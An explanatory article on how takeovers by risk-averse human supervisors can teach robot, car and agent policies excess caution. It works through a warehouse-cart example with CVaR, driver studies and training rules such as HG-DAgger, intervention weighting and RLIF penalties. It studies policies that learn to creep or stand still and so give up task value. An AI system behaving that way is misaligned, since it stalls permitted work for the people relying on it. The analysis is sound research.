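# Risk-averse human supervisors and the excess caution of policies trained on their takeovers

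## What a takeover tells a learning system, and what risk aversion adds

Engineers train many robots, cars and software agents under a human supervisor, who watches the machine work and can take control of it or stop it. Doing either is called a takeover (research papers mostly write "intervention"), and whatever the supervisor then does at the controls is the correction. Afterwards the machine continues by itself, and the record of the episode becomes training data. Takeovers are useful because a machine that has only copied demonstrations sooner or later drifts into situations that no demonstrator showed it, where its small errors accumulate. A person who steps in at that moment supplies an example where the data had none. But people also step in when nothing is going wrong, because they are uneasy, cannot tell what the machine has detected, or dislike even a small chance of harm. A machine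 trained on those takeovers can end up slow, overly cautious or idle.

Training changes the machine's policy, the rule that turns the current situation into an action or a probability for each possible action. A reward scores each step by the task's own objective. In robot experiments the reward is often sparse, for example one point when a pen lands in a bowl and nothing before that. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how robots can learn from takeovers, describes the usual goal of training as a policy that collects the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. Task value is that expected sum for a given way of acting. If the objective counts costs, such as seconds, task value is the negative of the expected cost. The prior policy is the one that exists before any training on takeovers, usually learned from demonstrations.

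### A session at the wheel

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, ran training sessions of this kind with a real car, which had to weave along a two-lane road past simulated stationary vehicles about 30 metres apart. The initial policy came from 10,000 recorded actions of a human driver. The policy steered and set the speed while a driver watched. When the driver judged the car's position unsafe, they took control by turning the steering wheel, guided the car back to where things looked safe, and pressed a button to return control to the policy. The researchers added only the driver's actions during these takeovers to the training set. After each round of roughly 2,000 new actions, they retrained the policy on everything collected so far, and they did this five times.

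Kelly and colleagues define safe states only as those the human expert judges safe, and the expert takes over whenever the car leaves them. They note that the driver has information the policy lacks. A single takeover therefore reflects a mix of what the driver saw, what the driver expected to happen next, and how much danger the driver would tolerate.

Other laboratories use different switches and instructions. In *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains a dexterous robot, the operator takes over when the current motion is likely to end in failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot cannot recover from, and lets go once recovery is possible again. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the operator a headset that draws the policy's next second and a half of motion around the robot. The operator squeezes a trigger before an expected error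 happens and releases it when the drawn path looks acceptable. An emergency stop ends the run without any correction. In other systems, the robot asks for help. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, classes these separately as "robot-gated". Software sets their takeover threshold, so the supervisor's caution matters less.

At each step, the record of a session typically holds the situation, the action carried out, and who was in control. Jiang and colleagues also store the motion that the policy had planned but did not execute, which is unusual and useful. Even then, the record doesn't show what would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened, which is what researchers would most like to know. To estimate that, they need counterfactual replay, a simulation of what the policy would have done without the takeover. Pronovost, Khetarpal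 and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, point to a second gap. A takeover shows that a behaviour should not continue, but not what should replace it. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground, and a policy can avoid every stop by never coming down.

Learning methods use the record in three ways. The oldest is to imitate the corrections, as Kelly and colleagues did. The second is to penalise what led to the takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step (a takeover penalty), then searches for the policy that collects the fewest penalties. The third is to train a model to predict takeovers. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) labelled each action in a video game by whether the human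 had blocked it, then trained a "Blocker" on those labels to do the blocking in the human's place.

Each of these can pass a supervisor's caution to the policy in its own way, but they all assume that a takeover is evidence about the task. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, are unusually explicit in separating the operator's behavior from the task. Their operator uses a foot pedal to label every step of a robot hand's training, and a model learns to forecast the next press. They keep this forecast out of the task reward because it "predicts operator behavior, not task cost".

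### The cart and the gap

Even a competent, attentive supervisor can override a policy whose choice is faster on average. In an invented example, a warehouse cart has to pass through a narrow gap. It can go fast, which takes 10 seconds and carries a 1% chance of a scrape that adds 200 seconds, or creep through in 20 seconds with a 0.1% chance of the same scrape. The expected time is 10 + 0.01 × 200 = 12 seconds for the fast pass and 20 + 0.001 × 200 = 20.2 seconds for the slow one. The prior policy goes fast, which saves 8.2 seconds on average, but the supervisor takes over and creeps through.

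Risk attitude is how someone weighs the spread of outcomes, especially the bad ones, against the average. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average and would have let the cart go. A risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, and accepts a worse average to make them rarer or milder. Risk aversion is not foolish. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They place expected cost at one end of a scale and the worst possible outcome at the other, where a car that must never crash "would never leave the garage".

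Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. At level α, it is the average cost over the worst α share of outcomes. With α = 5%, the worst 50 of 1,000 fast passes are 10 scrapes at 210 seconds each and 40 clean passes at 10 seconds each, which average (2,100 + 400) / 50 = 50 seconds. The worst 50 of 1,000 slow passes are one scrape at 220 seconds and 49 clean passes at 20 seconds each, which average 24 seconds. The slow pass has less than half the CVaR of the fast pass, so the supervisor's takeover makes sense by this measure.

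| | Clean pass | Chance of a scrape | Cost with a scrape | Expected cost | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 s | 1% | 210 s | 12 s | 50 s |
| Slow | 20 s | 0.1% | 220 s | 20.2 s | 24 s |

The general formula, which Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, take from Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α },

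where Z is the random cost and t is a threshold one is free to choose. For the fast pass the best threshold is 10, and the formula gives 10 + (0.01 × 200) / 0.05 = 50. For the slow pass it is 20, and the result is 20 + (0.001 × 200) / 0.05 = 24.

A simpler, widely used definition of CVaR, the mean of all costs at or above the 95th percentile, gives the wrong answer here. The 95th percentile of the fast pass is 10 seconds, and no outcome is below that, so the shortcut averages the whole distribution and gives 12 seconds. The shortcut works for costs that vary continuously, but it fails when a single value has a large share of the probability, as it does for any machine that usually finishes without incident. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, works through a similar case where the shortcut gives 20 and the exact CVaR is 30.

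The level α sets how risk-averse the supervisor is. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and the fast pass is better. As α shrinks, scrapes count for more, and the two passes tie at α = 18%. A supervisor who judges by the worst fifth of outcomes therefore leaves the cart alone, while one who judges by the worst tenth takes over. A supervisor who looks only at the single worst outcome prefers the fast pass again, because the slow cart can scrape too, and its worst outcome is 220 seconds, against 210 for the fast pass. That supervisor would presumably rather keep the cart out of the gap altogether, as in the example of the car kept in the garage.

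The argument so far assumes that the supervisor knows the odds, but supervisors mostly don't. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds, separate from any dislike of bad outcomes. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), which models how cautiously people drive, illustrates it with Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people choose the first urn when offered ten dollars for drawing red, and choose it again when offered ten dollars for drawing black. No single belief about the second urn could make it the worse bet both times.

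The fast pass stops being better on average once the chance of a scrape exceeds 5.1%. An ambiguity-averse supervisor who has seen the cart only a few times may be unable to rule out 6%, plan for 6%, and take over, without any particular dislike of scrapes. This is hard to tell apart from risk aversion from outside, because judging by the worst 5% of outcomes is equivalent to judging by the average while believing scrapes to be twenty times as likely as they are. Either way, the fast pass comes to 10 + 0.20 × 200 = 50 and the alternative to 20 + 0.02 × 200 = 24. Singh and colleagues rely on a general version of this fact. Any measure in the family they use, including CVaR, equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions, so one model can represent both a dislike of risk and a dislike of unknown odds.

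### Unneeded takeovers and excess caution

The takeover at the gap is unneeded, meaning that letting the policy continue would not have lowered expected task value. A takeover could still be needed even though 99 in 100 fast passes end without a scrape. If a scrape added 2,000 seconds, the fast pass would average 30 seconds and the slow one 22, so the supervisor would be right to step in every time, even though nearly every takeover would look pointless afterwards.

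Some training methods assume that unneeded takeovers are rare. In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues use a simulated supervisor that compares the estimated value of the policy's action with that of a reference action. If the policy's action is worse by more than a set amount, the supervisor takes over with a fixed probability, such as 95%. If the estimates tracked the task's true value, such a supervisor would have little reason to stop the fast cart.

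The rate of unneeded takeovers by real people is difficult to measure. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and compared the human's action with the robot's in the same situation. The human's action had the higher value in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. The other takeovers may still have been needed, because the comparison covers one action at a time and assumes that an expert policy acts from then on, whereas the robot's own policy might have kept making mistakes. The reward used to compute the values also counted only success at the task, so a takeover got no credit for preventing wear or damage.

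Excess caution is task value that a trained policy gives up without bringing risk below the level chosen for deployment, either because the risk was already below that level or because the extra care does nothing to reduce it. Suppose the warehouse's limit is one scrape in 50 passes. The fast cart already meets that limit at one in 100, so a policy that has learned to creep loses 8.2 seconds a pass to excess caution. If the limit is one scrape in 200, the fast cart fails and the same 8.2 seconds are needed to meet the limit. The takeover still counts as unneeded in this second case, since no expected value was at stake, but the slow policy it teaches is the right one there. Excess caution often takes the form of a safety margin, the distance, time or certainty that a supervisor demands beyond what avoiding harm requires.

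### Conservatism for statistical reasons

The word "conservative" has another meaning in offline reinforcement learning that is easy to confuse with this one. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log, without trying actions itself. The method estimates the value of each action and prefers the highest. Estimates are poor for actions that rarely appear in the log, and some are far too high, so the method picks those overestimated actions. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes this problem and one common defence, which is to keep the policy close to actions that the data support. Other methods lower the estimated value of poorly known actions.

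That pessimism comes from limited data in the log, not from an aversion to scrapes. Given thousands of fast passes and a handful of slow ones, a conservative offline method would be biased against going slowly. The pessimism also fades as data accumulate, whereas a supervisor who judges by the worst 5% of outcomes would still stop the fast cart if the 1% chance of a scrape were known exactly. But pessimism and risk aversion can reinforce each other. If a supervisor stops every fast pass, the log contains no completed ones, and a conservative method will then avoid going fast because it lacks data.

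## Finding out why supervisors take over

The warehouse example allowed only one reason for the takeover, the supervisor's dislike of bad outcomes. A real supervisor may take over for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A screen showing what the cart has detected would help a supervisor who wrongly thinks it has missed a shelf, but not one who knows the odds exactly and dislikes them.

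### Causes that need no loss of expected value

If supervisors take over because they are averse to rare harm, as in the example, their takeovers should be concentrated where the worst outcome is severe, even if the machine has long operated there without failure. This aversion should also persist as they gain experience, because it doesn't rest on a mistake about the odds.

Supervisors may also take over because they have wrong beliefs about the cart, and these takeovers look at first like those caused by risk aversion. The supervisor may doubt that the cart has detected the shelf, or may know that it has but doubt that it can steer past. A supervisor who overestimates the chance of a scrape by enough will take over even without being risk-averse. Such takeovers should cluster in unfamiliar places and after software updates, and become rarer as the supervisor learns what the cart can do.

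A private safety margin is more of a habit. A supervisor who likes half a metre between cart and shelf will step in at about that distance whether the shelf holds glassware or pillows. Such a margin can be recognised by a takeover threshold that stays steady for each supervisor but differs between supervisors.

Hard braking, sideways jerks and swaying cause bodily discomfort. If supervisors take over because of this discomfort, their takeovers should depend more on acceleration than on obstacles, and some should happen on empty bends. A supervisor watching from outside the vehicle shouldn't take over for this reason. These takeovers may be justified if the objective includes passenger comfort, since a jerky ride then lowers task value.

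Blame can make even a risk-neutral supervisor overcautious. Suppose a scrape at the gap earns the supervisor a reprimand that feels as bad as B seconds of delay. Creeping through adds 8.2 seconds of delay on average and lowers the chance of a scrape by 0.9 percentage points. A supervisor who is held responsible for both delays and scrapes takes over only if 0.009 × B exceeds 8.2, so the reprimand has to feel worse than about 911 seconds of delay. If the delay falls on somebody else, any reprimand is enough to make the supervisor take over. Takeovers from this cause should rise when others are watching or when an incident report names the supervisor, and fall if managers start holding supervisors responsible for lost time.

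### What Tesla drivers reported

Drivers' own accounts give some support to all five causes. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla owners by video call. Most used both Autopilot, Tesla's highway assistance, and an early test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software for city streets. The interviewers asked whether they switched the systems off, and why.

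Some drivers took over before the car began a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or unsafe, or didn't trust it. One described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, unsure how the car would accelerate, and "just not willing to find out". Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody learned what the car would have done. Another driver thought the car would probably have got through the corners safely, but it didn't drive the way they did. That sounds like either a private safety margin or discomfort, but we can't tell which from the interview.

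Some drivers took over on unfamiliar roads because of wrong or uncertain beliefs about the software. One driver heading into New York City said it might work there, but hadn't tested it there enough to feel comfortable. The nearest evidence that drivers take over to avoid blame concerns embarrassment. One owner switched the system off near a woman with a dog, thinking the car probably wouldn't hit them but might make a stupid-looking turn. Others took over because their passengers were nervous.

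Owners also described plenty of takeovers that were surely needed, such as when the software steered towards neighbouring cars or into the oncoming lane. The study is a poor measure of how common each motive is, because Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through Tesla forums and social media, 91% of the respondents were men, and a reason entered the list of categories if respondents mentioned it at least five times.

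### The California reports

Companies testing self-driving cars on California's roads have given the state written reports of disengagements, which are switches out of autonomous mode. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) analysed 14,282 of these reports from 2014 to 2020 in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*. Test drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues attribute these to drivers who felt uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or took over as a precaution because they lacked trust.

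The researchers' own coding only partly supports that reading. Three student workers marked the words that gave a cause in each description and sorted the causes into nine categories, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels. In the resulting counts, test drivers started 7,761 disengagements. Of these, 5,493 (71%) had a cause in the driving system, such as its planning or control, and only 1,534 (20%) fell into the test-driver category, which would include discomfort. The 80% figure measures only who started the disengagements, so the motive is an interpretation.

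The true share of precautionary takeovers could be higher or lower than a fifth. If a driver stepped in early because the planned path looked odd, the takeover might be recorded as a "planning discrepancy". Zhang and colleagues also dropped descriptions shorter than five words, which would remove a bare "driver discomfort", and excluded all reports from Apple and Uber because their wording hardly varied. Their one sample Uber entry reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion".

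Companies also had a legal reason to describe takeovers in terms of safety. Under the former rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control at once. Read strictly, that leaves out a takeover prompted by mere unease. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Final Statement of Reasons* for the replacement rule takes a broader view, describing the former reports as including "precautionary or routine interventions". Two companies could thus have logged the same nervous takeover differently.

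The California DMV (2026) released newer reports in February 2026, covering more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025, but they won't settle why supervisors take over. The replacement rule requires reports only of takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the driving system, so reports made under it will be even less useful for studying caution.

### Measurements from the road

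Instruments in the car avoid the wording problem but have others. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent collection, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. In about 60% of them, the driver wanted to turn, change lanes, or stop at a light or sign that the system wasn't built to handle, which had nothing to do with caution or error. A takeover penalty applied to this log would mostly penalize being near an intersection or an exit.

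Wang and Zhou then looked at 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. Where the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead, they computed the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). The lowest time to collision in the five seconds before a takeover had a median of 12.8 seconds, so most of these drivers were far from an imminent crash. In a separate screening for dangerous cases, only 142 of 3,662 takeovers with a usable reading were followed within five seconds by a time to collision below 2 seconds, although by then the driver was in control.

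To find out what prompted drivers to take over, Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people brake after a takeover. They started the model from the car's actual state one second earlier, simulated its driving for that second, and compared the resulting looming (closing speed divided by gap) with the looming under the assistance system. For every 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded the model's, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. The analysis covered 1,887 approaches, 308 of which ended in a takeover.

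We would expect this pattern if drivers had a private safety margin and stepped in when the car came closer, faster, than they would themselves. The effect is modest, though. Adding it to a model that already knew the speed and gap raised the probability of ranking a takeover moment above an ordinary one from 75.6% to 76.5%. Drivers who rightly foresaw danger would also produce this pattern. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing in, the lowest time to collision fell further in the next five seconds, so the trouble was often still growing when the driver acted. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their recordings can't establish what would have happened with the assistance left on.

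Supervisors are also sometimes right to doubt what the machine has seen. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases of rapid closing and found 97 in which a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's own record of what was ahead, or appeared there late or inconsistently.

A supervisor can have good evidence about what the controller has seen and still take over. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied cars that people drove remotely through Las Vegas, with a safety driver on board who could override them. The remote drivers announced their intentions aloud. Safety drivers took over 183 times in about 14,292 kilometres because of remote drivers' errors. Among the least experienced remote drivers, 27 takeovers came from braking too late for a sign or light, and in 25 of those the remote driver had already called it out. In those 25 cases the safety driver knew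 the remote driver had seen the sign or light but doubted the braking, and better information about what the remote driver had detected wouldn't have removed that doubt.

Takeovers per kilometre fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 kilometres, but that doesn't show that safety drivers were correcting a false belief, because the remote drivers were also improving. Hans and Adamy also couldn't determine whether the precautionary takeovers had been necessary, because they coded the causes afterwards from video, which can't show what would have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over.

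### Takeovers against slowness

The supervisors described so far mostly wanted the machine to be more careful, but many others want it to be less careful. One of the Tesla owners took over when in a hurry because the software was more cautious than they were, and another switched Autopilot off at traffic lights to pull away faster.

Engineers at Porsche and their colleagues found the same with a cruise control that sets its speed from map data. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier road study in which drivers noted why they intervened each time. Most interventions were voluntary adjustments to suit personal taste, with no other traffic involved. In one recording, the car slowed down early for two successive drops in the speed limit, and the driver pressed the accelerator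 four times in a row. In the note, the driver asked for later, smoother braking.

A log can easily miss an accelerator press of this kind. In the Porsche system, pressing the accelerator overrides the car only until the driver lifts their foot, whereas braking switches the function off until the driver turns it on again. A log that counts only switch-offs would therefore record every touch of the brake and miss all four presses of the accelerator. The supervisor would look more cautious than they are, and any policy trained on the log would be more cautious than the supervisor.

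The most detailed evidence on slowness comes from the simulated robot-arm experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, in which eight participants produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers had trained a reference policy for each task, which they used to estimate the value of any situation. Since the only reward comes at the goal, a situation d steps away from it has a value of about γ^d, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A higher value in this experiment therefore means that the goal is fewer steps away.

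They tested two explanations. If people react to bad actions, the robot's action at the moment of takeover should be worth clearly less than the best available one, but the ratio of the two values was nearly the same at takeovers as elsewhere. If people react to a lack of progress, value should have stalled or dropped over the preceding steps, and it had. Discounting explains part of this contrast. With γ = 0.99, an action that wastes one step still has 99% of the value of the best action, so the ratio barely drops. An arm that starts 100 steps from the goal and makes no progress for ten steps stays at a value of 0.37, when it could have reached 0.40.

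This result is not very surprising, because the researchers had told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making insufficient progress. The value estimates also ignore damage, so they would not reveal takeovers prompted by fear of a collision. Finally, stalled progress is a weak predictor of takeovers. On held-out data, a rule based on it caught 61% of takeover moments, compared with 45% for a rule based on action quality. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were takeovers, compared with 8% for random guessing at the same overall rate.

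Even so, the finding counts against simulated supervisors that react to one action at a time, like the one Luo and colleagues used. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by their final success under different supervisors. The ranking under four real people matched the ranking under a simulated supervisor that watched for stalled progress, but not the ranking under a simulated supervisor that judged single actions.

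Participants who took over because the robot was slow were often slow themselves. According to the reference policy, the average action in a correction implied a path to the goal 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. In 30% of the corrections, the arm ended up further from the goal than it had started. A policy that imitates these corrections could therefore learn to be slow.

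### When to expect caution and when impatience

Suppose a supervisor puts the probability that the machine is about to fail at p. Taking over now wastes c seconds if the machine would not have failed, and waiting until the failure is obvious loses H seconds if it does fail. A risk-neutral supervisor should take over at once when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is above c / (c + H), and should otherwise wait.

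For a robot arm that might drop a can on a table, c and H could both be 10 seconds, and the supervisor should wait until failure is more likely than not. Little happens during the wait, and the supervisor eventually loses patience. If the failure would waste 2,000 seconds, the threshold drops to about 0.5%, so the supervisor should step in on a faint suspicion. Risk aversion or fear of blame would lower the threshold further, but early takeovers at high stakes don't prove either.

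Reversibility affects H, because a mistake that the machine can undo loses only the time needed to undo it. When events move fast, the supervisor can't wait for better evidence. One Tesla owner recalled having less than half a second before a head-on collision, with both cars travelling at 40 miles an hour. At that speed, the gap between the cars shrinks by about 18 metres in half a second. The owner believed that the car would have corrected itself, but took over anyway.

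Simulated tabletop robot arms, where nothing breaks, are therefore close to the best place to find takeovers prompted by slowness, and city traffic is a good place to find takeovers prompted by anxiety. But low speed alone doesn't make a situation relaxed. In Hans and Adamy's data, 61% of the takeovers for impatience towards other road users or obstacles happened below 6 miles an hour, and two thirds of that group were at intersections and junctions.

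Many jobs mix the two. The warehouse supervisor may stop the cart from rushing the gap and, a minute later, speed it up in an empty aisle. Averaged over a shift, these takeovers might make the supervisor look unbiased, even though the policy learns to be too slow in one place and too fast in another. Schwager and colleagues report a related pattern in individual drivers, who intervened consistently on a few particular curves but not on similar ones.

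### What to log at each takeover

A test team can collect the reasons for takeovers while they are fresh. NVIDIA's test cars had an on-screen survey for this. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes a student project, sponsored by the company, that rebuilt the survey as a tablet app. After every disengagement, someone rates the comfort of the ride from 0 to 5, once for braking and acceleration and once for sideways motion. They then choose a cause: a safety issue, "intended and safe", the end of the drive, or something else. "Safety issue" opens a list that includes a collision threat, "Too Fast", "Too Slow", "Too Aggressive" and "Too Conservative". "Intended and safe" opens another list that includes "Proactive or Discretionary".

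The form's "Too Slow" and "Too Conservative" options are a real strength, because they let the team separate complaints about too much caution from complaints about too little. But in the beta version that Mehta and colleagues describe, both options are listed under "safety issue". A driver who takes over from a timid but safe car has to either call it unsafe or choose "Proactive or Discretionary", which could equally mean fear, habit, a stiff neck or worry about the boss. The app also has a separate form for moments of discomfort that didn't lead to a takeover. Those reports are valuable because the team can't learn what a supervisor tolerates from takeovers alone.

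The form has some practical problems. The co-pilot usually fills it in, rather than the driver who took over. The car can't return to autonomous driving until someone submits the form, which encourages quick answers. A shortcut button for deliberate disengagements on NVIDIA's private track enters 0, the worst possible rating, for both comfort scores, regardless of how comfortable the ride was. Anyone who trains a comfort model on these surveys should remove those entries first.

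Most of the causes leave traces that a team can record without asking anybody:

| What to log | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| First touch of the controls, and the later moment when the system switches off | What the supervisor reacted to, and what happened because of the reaction |
| Which control, including accelerator presses that leave the system on | Wanting more caution, or less |
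| What the machine had detected and what it planned to do | A false belief, or a justified doubt |
| Distance and closing speed at first touch | A steady personal margin, or a response to the stakes |
| Acceleration, jerk and progress over the preceding seconds | Discomfort, or a stall |
| The supervisor's experience with this place and software version | Beliefs that will change, or a lasting attitude |
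| Passengers, onlookers, and who answers for accidents and for delay | Blame, or a dislike of the harm itself |
| Comparable moments without a takeover | A real trigger, or something that is always there |

The two timestamps in the first row often differ. In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers started to brake or steer before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

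It is worth asking supervisors in any survey how likely harm would have been if they had let the machine continue. If a supervisor answers 10% for the warehouse gap, the team can check that belief against the cart's record. A supervisor who answers 1% but took over anyway is averse to the harm or to being blamed for it. Most people are poor at estimating small probabilities, so the answers will be rough, but they can separate a high estimate of the risk from an aversion to harm or blame, which no sensor can do.

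Even a prompt and honest answer describes only what the supervisor expected to happen. Replaying the takeover in simulation can test that expectation, but it can't show why the supervisor took over. People who took over from fear of blame also have good reason to tick "safety issue". Labels from other people can't replace the supervisor's own answer. When Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 of their clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals for only 79.4% of the clips, even though they covered only what the car was visibly doing, such as turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light.

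## How each training rule turns takeovers into caution

Most logs record that a supervisor took over but not why, so training treats a takeover made out of nervousness the same as a rescue. Suppose the warehouse supervisor takes over on 60% of fast passes through the gap and 5% of slow ones, but never when the cart stands still. As before, a fast pass takes 12 seconds on average and a slow one 20.2, so none of the takeovers on fast passes are needed. Depending on the training rule, a policy trained on these takeovers may keep going fast, creep, or stop.

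### Copying the corrections

A policy trained by imitation learns the supervisor's caution directly, because the corrections are its training examples. Suppose the log of one shift has ten steps per second and contains 100 fast approaches to the gap. In 60 of them, the supervisor takes over at the entrance and creeps through, which adds 12,000 slow steps. In the other 40, the cart goes through at full speed, which adds 4,000 fast steps. The cart drives another 84,000 steps elsewhere in the warehouse without a takeover.

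HG-DAgger, the method that Kelly and colleagues tested on a real car, would keep the 12,000 slow steps and discard the cart's own driving. The new data would contain no fast passes, even though the supervisor allowed 40. Only the original demonstrations could still lead the policy to drive faster.

Keeping all the data helps less than one might expect. The supervisor chose to go slowly on 60% of the passes, but 75% of the steps recorded in the gap are slow, because a slow pass takes twice as long and produces twice as many examples. If training minimises squared error, the policy learns the average of the recorded speeds, which here is 62.5% of full speed, so a pass takes 16 seconds.

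Some methods also give takeovers extra weight. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced intervention-weighted regression, which draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from everything else. Takeovers make up 12% of the cart's log, so each takeover step would count 7.3 times as much as any other step. Slow driving would then have 96% of the weight at the gap, and the averaged pass would take 19.2 seconds.

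Mandlekar and colleagues had good reason to give takeovers extra weight. In tasks such as putting a pod into a coffee machine, operators tend to step in where success depends on a few precise movements, and those moments are a small part of the data. The method also keeps the robot's own actions in the training data to stop its behaviour from changing too much between rounds, so the 40 permitted fast passes would still have some influence on the policy.

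*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) presents Sirius, a system for robots already at work. Sirius sorts steps into four classes: demonstrations, the robot's own actions, takeovers, and the moments just before a takeover. A step in class c gets the weight P*(c)/P(c), where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P*(c) is the share the designers want it to have. Takeovers get a high weight, and the moments before them get a low one because Liu and colleagues assume that the human believed the robot was about to fail. If the supervisor was merely uneasy, the method gives a low weight to good actions by the robot.

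The figures for the cart are calculated, not measured. The main results for both weighting methods are about task performance, which can improve whether the robot becomes more or less cautious. To measure the amplification, a team would have to train several policies on the same log with different weights, then compare their speeds and clearances.

The closest evidence comes from simulated driving and shows a benefit from weighting. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained cars with HG-DAgger and with intervention weighting, then tested them on unfamiliar roads. The HG-DAgger car reached its destination in 4% of tests and the intervention-weighted car in 64%. Li and colleagues credit the weighting with teaching the car a few key manoeuvres for escaping danger. However, they ran each method only once, with one human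 supervisor, and a success rate doesn't show how timidly a car drove. Extra weight amplifies whatever the corrections contain, so it helps when most of them avert real danger but does harm when most reflect the supervisor's nervousness.

### Penalising takeovers

A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives a poor example to copy. It would be better to learn to avoid the situation, and Luo and colleagues designed RLIF to do this. Written as a formula for action a in situation s at step t, its takeover penalty is

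r(s_t, a_t) = −1 if the supervisor takes over at step t + 1, and 0 otherwise.

Training then maximizes the expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where γ is the discount factor. The supervisor doesn't have to be skilled at the controls, because the policy learns from when the supervisor takes over. In one simulated hopping task, the supervisor scored about 15% of the reference level when in control, but the policy trained on its takeovers scored 108%. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials.

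The reward contains no information about pegs, holes or hopping, so all the information about the task has to come from the takeovers. The takeovers provided it in these experiments because the supervisors also took over when progress was poor. The operator of the robot arm did so whenever the policy seemed to be doing badly, which would include moving too slowly. The simulated supervisor judged actions by their value, and standing still has a low value for a robot that has to hop forward.

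Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of supervisor:

V* − V ≤ min{V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp} + δε/(1 − γ).

Here V is the value of the trained policy, V* that of the best possible policy, V_exp that of the supervisor's own policy, and V_ref that of the reference policy, which the supervisor uses to judge others. The supervisor tolerates a loss of value up to δ, and ε measures how often the trained policy acts differently from the supervisor's policy and the reference policy. The proof assumes that the supervisor takes over with probability β, which is above one half, when an action is worse than the reference by more than δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise.

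The warehouse supervisor does nearly the opposite, taking over on 60% of fast passes, which have the better expected time, and 5% of slow ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this supervisor. Under the RLIF reward, the expected penalty is 0.6 for a fast pass, 0.05 for a slow pass and 0 for standing still, so standing still scores best even though it never gets anything through the gap.

Discounting also makes delay attractive when the policy receives only penalties, although it usually encourages haste. In the robot experiments, the policy acted ten times a second with γ = 0.99, so postponing a penalty by one second reduced it by about 10%. A policy that expects a takeover at the gap can therefore improve its score by arriving later.

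### How large a penalty makes the cart creep or stop

An obvious repair is to put the task back into the objective. Suppose training minimises expected seconds plus λ seconds for every takeover, and that never passing the gap costs 60 seconds, perhaps because someone has to fetch the goods by hand. The costs are then

- fast: 12 + 0.6λ
- slow: 20.2 + 0.05λ
- standing still: 60.

Slow passing scores better than fast passing when 0.55λ exceeds 8.2, that is, when λ is above about 15. Standing still scores better than slow passing when 0.05λ exceeds 39.8, that is, when λ is above 796.

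| Penalty λ | Fast | Slow | Standing still | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 s | 20.2 s | 60 s | Fast |
| 10 s | 18 s | 20.7 s | 60 s | Fast |
| 15 s | 21 s | 20.95 s | 60 s | Slow |
| 100 s | 72 s | 25.2 s | 60 s | Slow |
| 800 s | 492 s | 60.2 s | 60 s | Standing still |

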